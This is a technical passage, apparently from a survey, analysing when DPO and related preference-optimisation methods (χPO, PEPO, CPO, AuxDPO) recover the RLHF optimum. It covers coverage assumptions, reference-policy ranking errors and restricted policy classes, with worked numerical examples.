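So far the comparisons have either included a response or left it out. Song and colleagues measure coverage on a scale and use it to bound how far each method can fall short of π*. They assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, so a policy's coverage is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. Lower values are better.

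*Global coverage* requires this ratio to be at most some constant C_glo for every possible policy. In the running example C_glo is 5, because the policy that always answers C gives that answer five times its reference probability. *Local coverage* requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref, so its constant is never larger than C_glo and can be much smaller.

The theorem for DPO assumes that the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε over responses from the reference policy. The policy's shortfall on the penalised objective is then at most of order C_glo × √ε. For a language model this bound is very weak, because C_glo is at least the number of possible responses, which is above 10⁵¹¹ for 100-token answers.

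Song and colleagues show that no proof could rely on local coverage alone. Their example again has three responses, of which π_ref covers two. If the implicit reward of both covered responses is too low by a small amount √ε, the policy's probabilities on them are too low by a factor of exp(−√ε/β), and the remaining probability goes to y₃. At β = 0.1, an error of √ε = 0.01 puts 9.5% of the probability on y₃. Since π_ref(y₃) is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is −∞.

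The infinite loss, like the separation in Xu, Fu and colleagues' theorem, comes from a reference probability of zero. If π_ref(y₃) were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the same 9.5% would produce a loss of about 2.2 units of reward. That is still a large loss from such a small error, and it grows as the reference probability shrinks.

The example works because the KL penalty averages over responses the trained policy produces, while the DPO loss contains log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. If the policy moves probability to a response outside the dataset, the true divergence rises but the loss doesn't reflect the increase.

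RLHF samples from the policy during training and penalises those samples directly. If the reward model's outputs also stay between −R and R, the policy's divergence from π_ref cannot exceed 2R/β, because the optimum must score at least as well as π_ref and no policy can gain more than 2R in reward to offset its divergence penalty. Local coverage within that bound is then enough, and the shortfall is at most of order C_local × √ε.

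Song and colleagues concede that the same counterexample would apply to RLHF if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score. They defend the assumption that rewards are bounded by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise them. The resulting bound on divergence from the reference policy can still be loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 100, which is enough for a policy to always give a response whose reference probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰. The theory explains why RLHF should be safer than DPO on poorly covered data, but it does not guarantee that RLHF will produce a good policy.

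Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds λ times KL(π ‖ π_ref), estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it cut the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%.

In the running example with only A and B compared, a very small λ selects the minimiser closest to π_ref, which gives C a probability of 0.22. This avoids the bad outcome in the table's third row but does not raise C's probability to 0.53, because the penalty contains no information about C's reward. With complete data, where DPO alone would recover π*, any positive λ keeps the policy from reaching it.

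### Stronger penalties: χPO

A different approach guarantees only that the learned policy will match those policies that the data cover well. It treats a response with little evidence behind it as if its reward were low, which work on offline reinforcement learning calls pessimism.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL-regularised optimum can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about exp(R/β). They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. The largest multiplier is then of order 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, it falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

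The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips the difference between the two responses to [−2R, 2R].

Their example has n comparisons and four responses. A safe response, a₀, has reward ½ and reference probability ½. Two rare responses, a₁ and a₂, each have reference probability 1/(2n), and one of them has reward 1 and the other 0. The fourth response, a₃, has reward 0 and the remaining probability. For large n, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. A learner that must choose between the two possible reward functions can then choose the wrong one.

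When n = 100 and β = 0.1, DPO with the wrong reward function gives the worthless rare response 60% of the probability and the safe one 40%. Its average reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. χPO with the same wrong reward function gives the safe response 93%, for an average of 0.47. Even with the best β for DPO, around 0.21, the safe response gets only 83%. Huang and colleagues show that DPO's disadvantage grows with n.

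The general guarantee covers any comparison policy π. With β suitably tuned, χPO's average reward falls short of π's by at most an amount proportional to

√( C^π log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C^π is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses from π. In the running example C^π is 1.7 for π* and 5 for the policy that always answers C. The coverage of other policies does not enter. For DPO, by contrast, the known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

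The conditions are substantial. The verdicts must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the class must contain the optimum for the new penalty, and both responses in every pair must come from π_ref. The best β depends on C^π, which the developer doesn't know, and a default choice of β replaces C^π with its square in the bound. The constant of proportionality also grows like e^(2R), which Huang and colleagues consider an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

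The guarantee is also about average reward without the KL penalty, so it does not ensure that χPO recovers π*. With perfect data and β = 1, χPO returns about (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) in the running example, which is much closer to uniform than π* is.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, raise two objections. One is that the four-response example changes the probabilities of responses that have no samples, which gradient descent would not do if each response had its own parameter. That is correct, but Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the effect to restricting the class of reward functions, and language models are restricted too.

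The other objection is more damaging in practice. Many datasets contain responses from other models, which breaks the assumption that the pairs come from π_ref. Rashidinejad and Tian construct three-response problems with rewards and logits between 0 and 1, in which the data cover the best response well and a poor response very thinly. If the poor response wins its one comparison, the policy moves towards it. With probability at least about 10%, DPO, IPO and, for β up to ⅓, χPO fall more than 0.15 short of the best average reward in the class. These failures can occur even when rewards are finite and no responses are missing from the data.

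### Bringing back a reward model: distillation

Fisch and colleagues deal with one-way verdicts by restoring the reward model and leaving out the reinforcement learning. They first fit an explicit reward r, then train the policy so that differences in its implicit reward f match differences in r:

L_distill(θ) = E[ ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − f(x,y₁) + f(x,y₂) )² ].

The pairs need no verdicts, so the developer can generate as many as they want. If r is the true reward, π_ref is positive everywhere and the pairs cover all responses, the minimiser is exactly π*. The proof is the chain argument from the previous section, with reward differences in place of log-odds. A real reward model outputs finite numbers, so the target gap is always finite and β again controls how far the policy moves.

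However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of r, which comes from the same incomplete comparisons. Fisch and colleagues therefore also consider a set of plausible reward models and look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over π_ref, after the KL penalty. They show in their second theorem that this policy is the regularised optimum for one reward model in the set, the one whose optimum has the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π).

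This statement, as printed, is not quite right for a finite list of rewards. With two responses, a uniform π_ref and the rewards (2, 0) and (0, 2), staying at π_ref is the best worst-case choice, but it is not optimal for either reward. The statement becomes correct if the set of rewards also includes all weighted averages of its members. In this example, π_ref is optimal for the average (1, 1).

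### Pessimism without knowing where the data came from: PEPO

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove the assumption that the pairs come from π_ref. Their method, PEPO, gets its pessimism from disagreement between models:

1. Split the comparisons into L separate parts.
2. Train a DPO-style policy on each part, with a limit on the differences in implicit reward and a correction that makes each policy infer smaller gaps from pairs with few verdicts.
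3. Put the L implicit rewards on a common scale, and for each response keep the lowest.
4. Use the regularised optimum for these lowest rewards as the final policy.

A response gets a high probability only if all L policies give it one, so a lucky win in one part of the data has little effect. The last step would require a sum over all responses, but PEPO avoids this by drawing a response from one of the policies and accepting it with a probability that depends on how closely the others agree. It needs more draws when the policies disagree more.

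For a tabular policy class and Bradley–Terry verdicts, PEPO's shortfall against any comparison policy π shrinks like √(C/N), where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how well the actual data distribution covers π. The algorithm uses neither C nor the data distribution. Unlike χPO's guarantee, this one is about J, the objective with the KL penalty, so π* itself can be the comparison policy. Because the shortfall from π* equals β times the divergence from it, PEPO recovers π* as the data grow, provided that they cover the responses π* favours.

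Of these results, this one comes closest to repairing the original claim, but it is far from applying to language models. Inside the square root, the bound also contains the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, which for 100-token answers is above 10¹⁰²². The theorem also requires an ensemble that grows with the logarithm of these numbers. For one prompt and three responses at 95% confidence, that already means 19 policies, whereas Barla and colleagues found two or three enough in their language-model experiments. Those experiments mostly combined the policies token by token, an approximation the theorem doesn't cover. χPO's guarantee extends to general policy classes but requires data from π_ref, while PEPO's allows data from any source but requires a tabular policy class. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have a guarantee that avoids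 both requirements.

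## When the reference policy ranks responses wrongly

The recovery proof requires the reference policy only to give every response a positive probability, so the policy can strongly favour bad responses over good ones. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requirement is too weak, because DPO and two-stage RLHF optimise the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A bad enough reference policy prevents that. If the paper is right, the proof lacks an assumption that often fails in practice.

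### The proposed condition

Take a pair in which y_w has the higher reward, and write

δ(π) = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x),

which is positive when the policy π is more likely to produce y_w than y_l. The formula for the regularised optimum π* adds the reward difference Δr, divided by β, to the reference policy's value:

δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + Δr/β.

So π* ranks y_w first only if δ(π_ref) > −Δr/β. Otherwise the reference policy's preference for y_l is too strong for the reward difference to overcome, and π* keeps the wrong order. This follows directly from the formula. Yang and colleagues also present a theorem, which is disputed, that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the inequality holds for every pair in the dataset.

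They also define an "undesirable solution space", which contains every policy with δ(π_ref) < δ(π) < 0. Such a policy favours y_w more than the reference policy did, but still gives y_l the higher probability. They argue that DPO can get stuck there while its loss keeps falling.

### A test with two responses

Suppose π_ref gives y₁ a probability of 0.1 and y₂ a probability of 0.9, the reward of y₁ is higher by 1, and β = 1. Then δ(π_ref) is −2.20, which is below −1, so the condition fails. The regularised optimum gives y₁ a probability of only 0.23.

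The table compares four policies. The second column gives the DPO loss when the data contain both verdicts at their Bradley–Terry rates, with y₁ winning 73% of the time. The third gives the loss when y₁ wins every comparison in the data.

| Probability of y₁ | Loss, both verdicts | Loss, only wins for y₁ | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (π_ref) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.10 |
| 0.23 (π*) | 0.582 | 0.313 | 0.16 |
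| 0.50 | 0.696 | 0.105 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 1.194 | 0.012 | −0.86 |

With both verdicts, the loss is lowest at π*. DPO therefore recovers the regularised optimum in a case where, according to the theorem, it cannot. Raising the probability of y₁ to 0.5 would even leave the loss slightly higher than before training.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO and RLHF share this optimum when the data contain the true preference rates, no matter how badly the reference policy ranks the responses.

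When y₁ wins every comparison, the loss has no finite minimum, for the reason given in the previous section, and DPO moves away from π*. The same happens with a good reference policy. If π_ref gives y₁ a probability of 0.9, the condition holds and π* gives it 0.96. The one-way loss is again 0.313 at π*, and the loss still falls towards zero as the probability of y₁ approaches 1.

### Where the proof changes the data

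The proof in Yang and colleagues' appendix uses different data for its two directions. To show that the condition is sufficient, they argue that π* satisfies the maximum-likelihood condition for the Bradley–Terry model, but this is true only if the data include the worse response's wins at the proper rate.

To show that the condition is necessary, they take a pair that violates it and shift a little probability from y_l to y_w, which raises δ by 2ε. They calculate the change in the loss as

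p₀ log( σ(Δr) / σ(Δr + 2βε) ),

where p₀ is the pair's share of the data. This is negative, so they conclude that π* does not minimise the DPO loss. But the calculation counts only verdicts in favour of y_w. The reference policy has also dropped out of the formula, so the same argument would rule out π* for pairs that satisfy the condition. In the example, a shift with ε = 0.5 lowers the one-way loss from 0.313 to 0.127, but raises the loss with both verdicts from 0.582 to 0.665.

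The equivalence holds for every reference policy that meets the other assumptions if the data contain both verdicts for every pair of responses, and it fails for every reference policy if the data contain only wins for the better response. The proposed inequality makes no difference in either case. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Yang and colleagues give the DPO optimum, without any condition, as δ(π_ref) + Δr/β, which equals δ(π*).

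The notation probably contributes to the error. In the DPO loss, y_w is the response that won a particular comparison, which in 27% of the example's comparisons is the worse one. Yang and colleagues also use y_w for the response with the higher reward. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by ordering the two responses independently of which one won. Its loss is −log σ(Y·d), where Y is +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did, and d is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's.

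Minimising a one-way loss would take the policy out of the undesirable solution space. One could defend the theorem by arguing that developers do minimise such a loss, because most datasets have a single verdict per pair, but this would undermine the warning about that space.

### Relative change and absolute rank

The part of the argument that still holds is that DPO rewards a change relative to the reference policy. A low loss therefore does not mean that the preferred response is now more probable than the rejected one.

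In the example, the undesirable solution space consists of all policies that give y₁ a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and π* is one of them. More generally, π* lies in this space whenever δ(π_ref) is below −Δr/β. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also gives the worse response a higher probability than the better one here, and they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. A method that always avoids the space therefore cannot recover π* in such cases.

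Such cases seem to be common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in a preference dataset violated their inequality. The standard deviation of δ(π_ref) was 46.7, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20. That average implies a mean reward difference of 0.02, or a 50.5% preference under the Bradley–Terry model, so their rewards were probably on some other scale. But even a reward difference of 1 for every pair would leave about 37% of pairs in violation, if δ(π_ref) roughly follows a bell curve.

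Even a good reference policy can rank responses wrongly. Each additional token lowers a response's probability, so long responses tend to rank below short ones, but Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the related training problem "premature satisfaction". DPO's push towards a winning response weakens as δ rises above its starting value, even if δ is still negative. In their example, with β = 1, training raises δ from −3 to −1 and the weight on a win for y_w falls from 0.5 to 0.12, although y_l is still more probable.

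A rise of 2 in δ corresponds to a predicted preference of 88% for y_w. If 88% of labellers do prefer y_w, DPO should stop there. That is too early if the developer wants y_w to be the more probable response.

A better reference policy helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues tried a model trained with SimPO, a method whose loss has no reference policy. Even this model gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

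### Remedies that change the optimum

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO). It adds γ times the average of δ(π) to the RLHF objective, so the policy earns a bonus for making preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. After an approximation that replaces the optimal policy's probabilities with the reference policy's, the loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ( β(δ(π_θ) − δ(π_ref)) − m ), where m = γ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ).

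The margin m makes training raise the probability of y_w further before the gradient weakens. Yang and colleagues derive a threshold for γ above which the CPO optimum ranks every preferred response first. In the example, this threshold is 0.108.

This guarantee also depends on which preference labels the data contain. At γ = 0.12, their formula gives y₁ a probability of 0.53. But the formula holds only if the margin always favours y₁, and in the loss it favours whichever response won. When the data contain both labels at Bradley–Terry rates, minimising the loss gives y₁ a probability of 0.43, so y₁ still ranks second. The two responses become equally likely at a γ of about 0.146.

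The margin as written is also hard to use with language models, because a response with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ would make m enormous for any ordinary γ. Yang and colleagues describe a version with a constant margin, which they call the most practical form.

Yuan and colleagues suggest a simpler change, Hybrid-DPO, which replaces δ(π_ref) with zero when it is negative. (They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it is unrelated to the HyPO of the previous section.) With both verdicts, Hybrid-DPO gives y₁ a probability of 0.65 in the example.

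Both remedies can rank the better response first, but the resulting policy is then no longer π*. In the example, any policy that gives y₁ at least half the probability has a J of −0.01 or less, which is worse than the untrained reference policy. A developer who wants y₁ to rank first can instead lower β. When β is below about 0.455, π* itself ranks y₁ first, and ordinary DPO with both verdicts recovers it.

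The remedies may still produce better models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Yang and colleagues report a win rate of 32.6% for CPO and 28.9% for DPO. They also deliberately weakened reference policies by fine-tuning them on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset. With these weakened policies, CPO had length-corrected win rates of 24% to 28% on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of user requests, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. This is good evidence that a margin helps when the starting model is poor, but it does not test whether either method reached its optimum.

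The evidence on clipping is mixed. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% for Hybrid-DPO over DPO. Yang and colleagues tested the same clipped loss as a baseline, and it reached a length-corrected win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. They don't report a score for ordinary DPO with the same judge and reference policy, so their test does not show whether clipping helped.

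### What a low loss guarantees

Contextual preference accuracy, the measure from Wills and colleagues discussed with the recovery proof, depends only on change from the reference policy. It is the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. An unchanged ratio counts as half. In the two-response example, π* scores 73%, the maximum, although it gives the winner the higher probability in only 27% of comparisons. Wills and colleagues stress that a high score does not show that responses have improved.

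Some evaluations now report relative and absolute measures separately. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies models that go through several rounds of DPO. Its relative measure is the share of pairs in which the policy favours the chosen response more than the original model did, and its absolute measure compares the policy's average token probabilities for the two responses.

Wills and colleagues connect the loss to their measure with a calibration bound. If L is a policy's population loss, L* the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, P the policy's contextual preference accuracy and P* the highest possible accuracy, then

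P* − P ≤ √( 2(L − L*) ).

The proof starts with one pair. Let η be the true probability that the first response wins and q the predicted one. The excess loss on this pair is the KL divergence between two coin flips with heads probabilities η and q. By Pinsker's inequality, |η − q| is at most the square root of half this divergence. Picking the less likely winner lowers expected accuracy by |2η − 1|. Since q must then be on the wrong side of ½, this reduction is at most 2|η − q|. Averaging over pairs gives the bound, which Wills and colleagues present as a standard property of the logistic loss.

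The bound guarantees an accuracy within one percentage point of the maximum only if the excess loss is at most 0.00005. It can be loose. For the reference policy in the example, it allows a shortfall of 47 points, while the actual shortfall is 23. The same proof shows that an excess loss of 0.00005 keeps the average error in the predicted preference probabilities below half a percentage point. A small error in these probabilities is closer to what recovering π* requires than high accuracy is.

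Developers can't determine the excess loss from a training curve. The policy in the table's last row has a one-way loss of only 0.012, but its population loss is 0.61 above the minimum. L* also allows predictors that no single reward could produce, so DPO may be unable to reach it, a problem discussed under "When no single reward explains the preferences".

### Ranking accuracy in earlier models

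In 2024, Chen and colleagues drew attention to the difference between relative and absolute preference. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Several open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

They also used the formula for the optimum to estimate how accurate a perfectly trained model would be. On one dataset, Zephyr 7B DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 54% by average probability per token. They estimated that perfect training would raise these figures to at least 90% and 86% respectively, with the exact values depending on β.

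This is evidence that the trained model was far from π*, but the size of the gap is uncertain. When everyone who rated a pair agreed, Chen and colleagues set the share who preferred the winner to just under 1. A few raters can easily agree by chance, so this probably exaggerates the reward differences and makes the perfectly trained model look more accurate than it would be.

They then trained models themselves on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered training pairs when the validation loss was lowest. They explain this with a theorem, which shows that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by c = −δ(π_ref), DPO corrects the order only once the loss on that comparison falls to −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1 and c = 46.7, one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data, the loss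 has to fall from 0.693 to 0.009.

Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to producing high ranking accuracy. But the fact that DPO corrects few wrongly ordered pairs does not by itself show that it missed its optimum. If we make the bell-curve assumption used above for Yang and colleagues' data, and every pair has a reward difference of 1, even π* would correct only about 18% of the wrongly ordered pairs.

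Higher ranking accuracy did not always mean better responses. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

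## When the policy cannot represent the optimum

In the two-response example of the previous section, DPO could reach any policy, because a single free probability can describe every possible policy. A language model is more constrained, because changing a weight to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. There may be no setting of the weights that produces π*. The recovery proof rules this out by assuming that the policy class contains π*.

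Gopalan and colleagues show that, without that assumption, DPO need not find the best policy in the class, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited preference data drawn from a Bradley–Terry model. In their smallest example, DPO training lowers the model's average reward.

### DPO as a projection

The implicit rewards of the policies in a tabular class include every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. For a model with d parameters, the implicit rewards form a surface of at most d dimensions in a space with one dimension for every prompt-response pair. The true reward usually lies off this surface, and DPO can only reach points on it.

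The loss determines which point. As in the calibration bound, a pair's excess loss is the KL divergence from the true win probability p to the predicted one q. Minimising the population loss therefore means minimising

Σ n(y,y′) · KL( p(y,y′) ‖ q(y,y′) ),

where n(y,y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′. Gopalan and colleagues call this a weighted projection of the true reward onto the surface.

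When the policy class cannot represent the true reward, the number of times each pair of responses is compared affects which policy DPO returns. The DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts preference labels, not how often it produces good responses, so within a restricted class the policy that predicts best can be a poor one to sample from.

### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues' example has one prompt and three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

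(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0) and has an average reward of 1. Relative to response 3, the implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0), so every policy in the class places response 3 midway between the other two, although it has the lowest true reward. A positive θ favours response 1, and a negative θ favours response 2, which has the highest true reward.

Suppose β = 1 and labellers compare only responses 1 and 3. The true log-odds are 1 and the predicted log-odds are θ, so DPO fits the data perfectly at θ = 1. The policy is then about (0.67, 0.09, 0.24). The best response has lost nearly three quarters of its probability, and the average reward has fallen to 0.85.

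If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives σ(θ) + σ(2θ) = 0.694, so θ ≈ −0.43. The table compares these results with the best policy in the class and with π*. It also includes a dataset that Gopalan and colleagues tested, with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each of the other two pairs.

| Policy at β = 1 | θ | Probabilities | Average reward | J |
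|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only 1 and 3 compared | 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, counts of 50, 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Best policy in the class | −0.995 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| π* | outside the class | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 | 1.31 |

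Training raises the average reward above 1 if θ is negative and lowers it below 1 if θ is positive. DPO chooses a positive θ if labellers compare responses 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs, assuming those two are equally common. A developer who doesn't know the rewards can't tell whether a dataset exceeds this threshold.

A smaller β does not help. At β = 0.1, comparing only responses 1 and 3 gives θ = 10, so the policy almost always answers with response 1. Its average reward is very close to 1, while the best policy in the class gets almost 2.

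Changing the loss function may not help either. Gopalan and colleagues also tried IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap in log-ratios. With the skewed counts, it gave θ = 0.10, a smaller move in the same wrong direction.

The example needs unusual data, in which some pairs appear more often than others. Gopalan and colleagues assume that both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, but a uniform reference policy would produce all three pairs equally often, and DPO would then move in the right direction. The skewed counts therefore require another way of choosing pairs. Such methods are common in practice. For example, a developer may pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

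Even with equal counts, DPO can lower the average reward. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the reference policy is uniform, and the policy class has probabilities proportional to (e^(3θ), 1, e^(2θ)). With equal counts and β = 1, DPO gives θ = −0.055, and the average reward falls from 3.67 to 3.63. The fall is small, but the best policy in the class has a positive θ. This happens because σ flattens at large reward gaps. Gaps of 9 and 10 both give win rates above 99.9%, so they affect the loss almost identically, and a gap of 1 influences the fit far more than its size warrants.

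### Why RLHF with the true reward does better

The second stage of two-stage RLHF chooses from the same restricted policy class, but by a different criterion. If the reward model is exact, this stage maximises J itself, so by definition it finds the best policy in the class.

This also means the average reward can't fall below the reference policy's. The reference policy belongs to the class and its KL penalty is zero, so its J equals its average reward. The RLHF policy's J is at least as high, and its average reward is its J plus a non-negative penalty. In the example, RLHF reaches θ = −0.995 regardless of the comparison counts.

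*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF and DPO as two kinds of projection. As the derivation of the optimum showed, a policy π falls short of π* on the RLHF objective by β times KL(π ‖ π*). The second stage of RLHF therefore finds the policy in the class with the smallest divergence from π*, averaged over the responses the policy itself produces. DPO minimises the divergence between the preferences in the data and those the policy implies, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. If π* is outside the class, the two minimisers need not coincide.

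RLHF's advantage depends entirely on the reward model. When labellers compare only responses 1 and 3, no reward model can learn the reward of response 2 from the data, so RLHF has no exact reward to optimise. A fairer test gives 98% of the comparisons to that pair and 1% to each of the other two pairs. With unlimited data, a reward model with a separate number for each response recovers the true rewards, up to a constant, and RLHF finds the best policy in the class. DPO gives θ = 0.91, and its average reward is still about 0.85.

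The reward model must also be more flexible than the policy. Suppose it can express only the rewards (c, −c, 0), the ones the policy class implies. With comparisons of responses 1 and 3 alone, it fits c = 1, and reinforcement learning then returns θ = 1, as DPO does. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, the fitted reward is some policy's implicit reward, and that policy is optimal for it. Their theorem with a reference policy assumes that the policy class contains the minimiser of the DPO loss over all policies. Shi and colleagues show that the two methods give equal results without this assumption.

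### Small departures from the reference policy

The difference between DPO and RLHF is easiest to analyse when β is large, because both methods then stay close to the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues replace the curved surface of implicit rewards with the flat surface tangent to it at the reference policy. This requires each response's score, the rate at which its log-probability changes with the parameters. In the example, the scores of the three responses at θ = 0 are 1, −1 and 0, and the implicit rewards are βθ times these scores.

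For RLHF, they approximate the average reward by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic:

J(θ) ≈ J(θ₀) + g·(θ − θ₀) − (β/2) (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the reference policy's parameter vector, g is the gradient of the average reward at that point, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each small change in the parameters alters the response probabilities. The maximum is at

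θ = θ₀ + F⁻¹g / β,

which is a natural gradient step, meaning a gradient step that allows for how much each parameter affects the distribution. (If F has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) In the example, g = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 and F = (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so βθ = −0.5.

DPO with equal counts gives βθ = −0.43 for every β, because the differences in log-ratio are exactly proportional to θ in this class. The RLHF value changes from about −0.53 at β = 10 to −0.995 at β = 1, and approaches −2 as β shrinks. The local theory is accurate only for β well above 1, while the usual values of β are nearer 0.1.

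The difference between −0.43 and −0.5 comes from the curvature of σ. If the rewards are a tenth as large, all the win rates are close to 50%, where σ is nearly straight, and both methods give βθ = −0.050. More generally, when β is large and reward differences are small, DPO agrees with RLHF on any policy class if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. The DPO loss is then approximately proportional to the variance of r − f under the reference policy, which the natural gradient step also minimises. A restricted class then does little harm to DPO unless developers choose the pairs in some other way.

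### How AuxDPO adds the missing freedom

The local formula for RLHF depends on the reward only through g. Two reward functions with the same g therefore lead to the same policy. Gopalan and colleagues show that this happens exactly when their difference δ satisfies

Σ_y π_ref(y) δ(y) s(y) = 0,

where s(y) is the score of response y. With several prompts, the sum also averages over them.

For the three responses, the condition reduces to δ(1) = δ(2). A small change in θ moves probability between responses 1 and 2 and leaves response 3 at one third, to a first approximation. RLHF can therefore ignore any bonus that responses 1 and 2 share. The true reward splits into a part that θ can express and a shared bonus:

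(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

DPO cannot represent the bonus separately. Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 push θ up to fit response 1's wins, and comparisons of responses 2 and 3 push it down to fit response 2's wins. The balance between the two depends on the counts.

AuxDPO gives the bonus a place of its own. Gopalan and colleagues add an auxiliary variable δ(y) to each response's implicit reward, so the predicted log-odds become

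f(y₁) − f(y₂) + δ(y₁) − δ(y₂).

Training then minimises the usual loss over θ and δ together, subject to the condition above on δ. Near the reference policy, f + δ can express any reward function, so it can match the true log-odds of every pair at once, and the counts no longer affect the minimiser. After training, the developer discards δ and keeps θ.

In the example, δ cancels from the comparison of responses 1 and 2, so 2βθ = −1 and βθ = −0.5. Gopalan and colleagues obtained −0.50 with both the skewed and the equal counts, and an average reward of 1.20. Labellers must still compare all the responses, because if they compare only responses 1 and 3, infinitely many combinations of θ and δ satisfy the condition for a perfect fit, βθ + δ(1) − δ(3) = 1.

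The method also shares the limits of the local theory. Its constraint uses scores at the reference policy, so at β = 1 it still returns θ = −0.5, although the best θ is −0.995. The resulting J is 1.12, only slightly above the 1.11 of DPO with equal counts.

The constraint is also difficult to apply to language models. Gopalan and colleagues use one auxiliary variable, δ, for each response in the dataset, and the constraint requires a weighted sum of the responses' gradient vectors to be zero. When there are fewer responses than trainable parameters, these vectors are normally linearly independent, so the only exact solution sets every δ to zero, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, they replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each small batch and add a term that keeps δ away from zero. A batch of a few responses gives only a crude estimate of an average over all possible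 responses. AuxDPO beat DPO in their language-model tests, but the theorem may not explain that result.

### Four combinations of reward class and policy class

Gopalan and colleagues compare DPO with an RLHF procedure that has access to the true reward. In practice, the reward model, like the policy, is a network with limited capacity. Shi and colleagues therefore consider separately whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains π*. They otherwise keep the assumptions of their recovery result and measure performance by J.

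Their bandit problems mostly use the same one-parameter family as above, with different rewards. Responses 1 and 2 both have a reward of 1, and response 3 has a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform, so its average reward is 2/3.

With this policy class, the DPO loss is lowest at the reference policy, θ = 0, whatever β is and however bad response 3 is. The comparison of responses 1 and 2 is a tie, which θ = 0 fits exactly. The gradients from the other two comparisons cancel at θ = 0 because responses 1 and 2 are equally good.

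RLHF with the true reward moves away from the uniform policy if β is small enough. Moving θ far in either direction makes response 3 rare. At β = 0.1, the best choices are θ ≈ 10 and θ ≈ −10, where the policy almost always gives one of the two good responses and J is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the uniform policy. For β above 1/3, the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward, and RLHF also stays at the uniform policy.

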